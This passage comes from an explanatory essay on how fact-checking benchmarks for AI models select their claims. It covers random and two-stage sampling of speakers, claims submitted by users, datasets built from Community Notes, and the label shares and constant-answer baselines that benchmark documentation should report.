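Another problem is that nobody ever made these true claims. They are accurate corrections of rumours, and they may be easier or harder to confirm than the true things people say. A model's specificity on them is therefore weak evidence of how often it would reject a real user's true claim.

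### Drawing speakers at random

Greene and colleagues suggest that fact-checkers supplement their usual work by checking a random sample of members of Congress, spread across states and levels of seniority. They propose this to make fact-checking fairer and more transparent, but it would also produce a very good benchmark. Researchers could draw members at random, then draw passages from their speeches and posts, and give a verdict on every checkable claim in those passages, whether or not it was interesting. They would then know each claim's chance of selection, and every member would have some chance of being included.

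The main drawback is that researchers must sample many claims to find enough false ones. If 5% are false, a sample of 1,000 contains about 50. A model that catches 40 of these has a recall of 80%, with a 95% margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Researchers would need to sample about 12,400 claims to get as many false ones as AVeriTeC's test split has.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues paid crowdworkers €40,835 to build AVeriTeC, or about €9 for each claim in the finished dataset. At that price, 12,400 claims would cost about €111,000. The cost would probably be much higher, because its annotators could follow an article by a journalist who had already researched the claim.

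A two-stage sample would take fewer verdicts. Suppose a model quickly screens 10,000 claims and flags 2,000 as suspicious, including 400 of the 500 false ones. Researchers then check all the flagged claims and a random tenth of the rest, which takes 2,800 verdicts and finds about 410 false claims. Because they set the chances of selection themselves, they know that each claim from the unflagged group should count ten times. The sample therefore still represents all 10,000 claims, while keeping most of the efficiency of a journalist who checks only suspicious ones.

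Researchers who sample claims at random must still decide whose claims to include. A member of Congress with ten million followers and one with ten thousand would have the same chance of selection unless the researchers weighted by audience. Viral posts by anonymous accounts would need a separate sample. The claims would also go out of date, so researchers would have to keep drawing new ones, as Rothermel and colleagues do with fact-checkers' claims.

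### Claims that users submit

Claims that people ask about are probably the closest available match to the claims an assistant receives. *Beyond Benchmarks*, a July 2026 study by Lenz, uses data from the company's own fact-checking platform. It took the 1,000 most recent eligible claims that users had submitted since May and had five models with web search rate each one on a five-step scale from True to False.

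The mix of claims is very different from a fact-checker's archive. Only 17% were about politics, and some were very specialised, such as one about the electrical properties of used transformer oil. At least three of the five models agreed on a rating for 885 claims, and 71% of those ratings were True or Mostly True. Nobody has established the correct verdicts, so the actual share of true claims hasn't been measured. But if 71% is even roughly right, a model tuned to AVeriTeC's share of false claims would be far too likely to rate these users' claims false.

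In the study's headline result, the five models did not all agree on 63% of the 997 claims for which each gave a usable rating. Most of that disagreement was mild. The ratings were at most one step apart, such as True and Mostly True, on 400 claims, and one model answered True while another answered False on only 34. The study had no correct verdicts to compare the ratings with, so it can't show which models were right.

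The study acknowledges that users' choices also affect which claims are included. People who visit a fact-checking site may have more doubts, or odder questions, than people who ask a chatbot something in passing. The company left out claims that users had marked private, merged near-duplicates, and rewrote the rest to remove emotional or ambiguous language. Each step is reasonable, but merging duplicates hides how often people ask about the same rumour, and rewriting removes the loaded wording that a real assistant has to deal with.

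For *CommunityFact*, Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) relied on a different group of users, the volunteers who write Community Notes on X. They took notes from 2025 that other users had rated helpful, kept those about politics or finance in five languages, and had GPT-5.5 turn the notes and the posts they responded to into 15,992 short claims. A claim is labelled false if it comes from the post and the note refutes it, and true if the note supports or clarifies it. Under this rule 62% of the claims are true, so always answering "true" would be correct more often than always answering "false".

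Those true claims all come from posts that someone thought needed a correction, or from the corrections themselves, so they still aren't a representative sample of what people say on X. The labels also depend on the notes being right. When the researchers independently checked a sample, they agreed with 90.3% of the labels.

### What the documentation should say

Since no way of sampling suits every use, a benchmark's documentation should tell readers enough to judge whether it suits theirs:

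- where the claims came from, and from what dates
- who chose them, and by what criteria
- what the builders discarded, and how much of it
- the share of claims with each label
- what each constant answer would score on every metric reported
- results for each label separately

AVeriTeC does well on most of these. Schlichtkrull and colleagues list all 50 fact-checking organisations with their shares of the claims, explain what they discarded and why, and give label shares and F1 for each label. Their results tables don't include a baseline that gives every claim the same label.

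Geng and colleagues describe the biases of each version of M4FC and say which versions not to train on. They warn, for example, that in the unbalanced multilingual version nearly all the true claims are in English or Portuguese, and all the Arabic claims are false.

CommunityFact's documentation describes its filters in detail and gives the number of true and false claims for each language and subject. Its main results table gives macro F1 for each of those groups, but not for each label, and doesn't include a baseline that gives the same answer to every claim. Based on the published counts, a baseline that always answers "true" would get a macro F1 of 38.6% on the test set. That is higher than the scores of GPT-5-nano without search or extended reasoning (38.1%) and Ministral-8B (36.7%).

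A paper can report a baseline in one sentence. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (November 2026) does this, stating that always answering "refuted" would score 66% on its 100 AVeriTeC claims and that readers should compare every accuracy figure for those claims with this number. It also warns that its results do not estimate performance on unseen claims, because its authors used all 100 claims while developing their system.

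The other study is *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* by Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026). They had learnt the value of such a baseline from an earlier experiment, in which the model they used as a judge was right less often than a constant answer. For the new one, they drew 300 AVeriTeC claims, with 105 for each of the two common labels and 45 for each of the rare ones. They report that a constant answer would score 35% on this sample, and say that accuracy on it doesn't estimate accuracy on the full dataset. Their best single judge was right on 186 claims, or 62%. That is well above the sample's baseline, but always answering "refuted" would also score 62% on AVeriTeC's test split.
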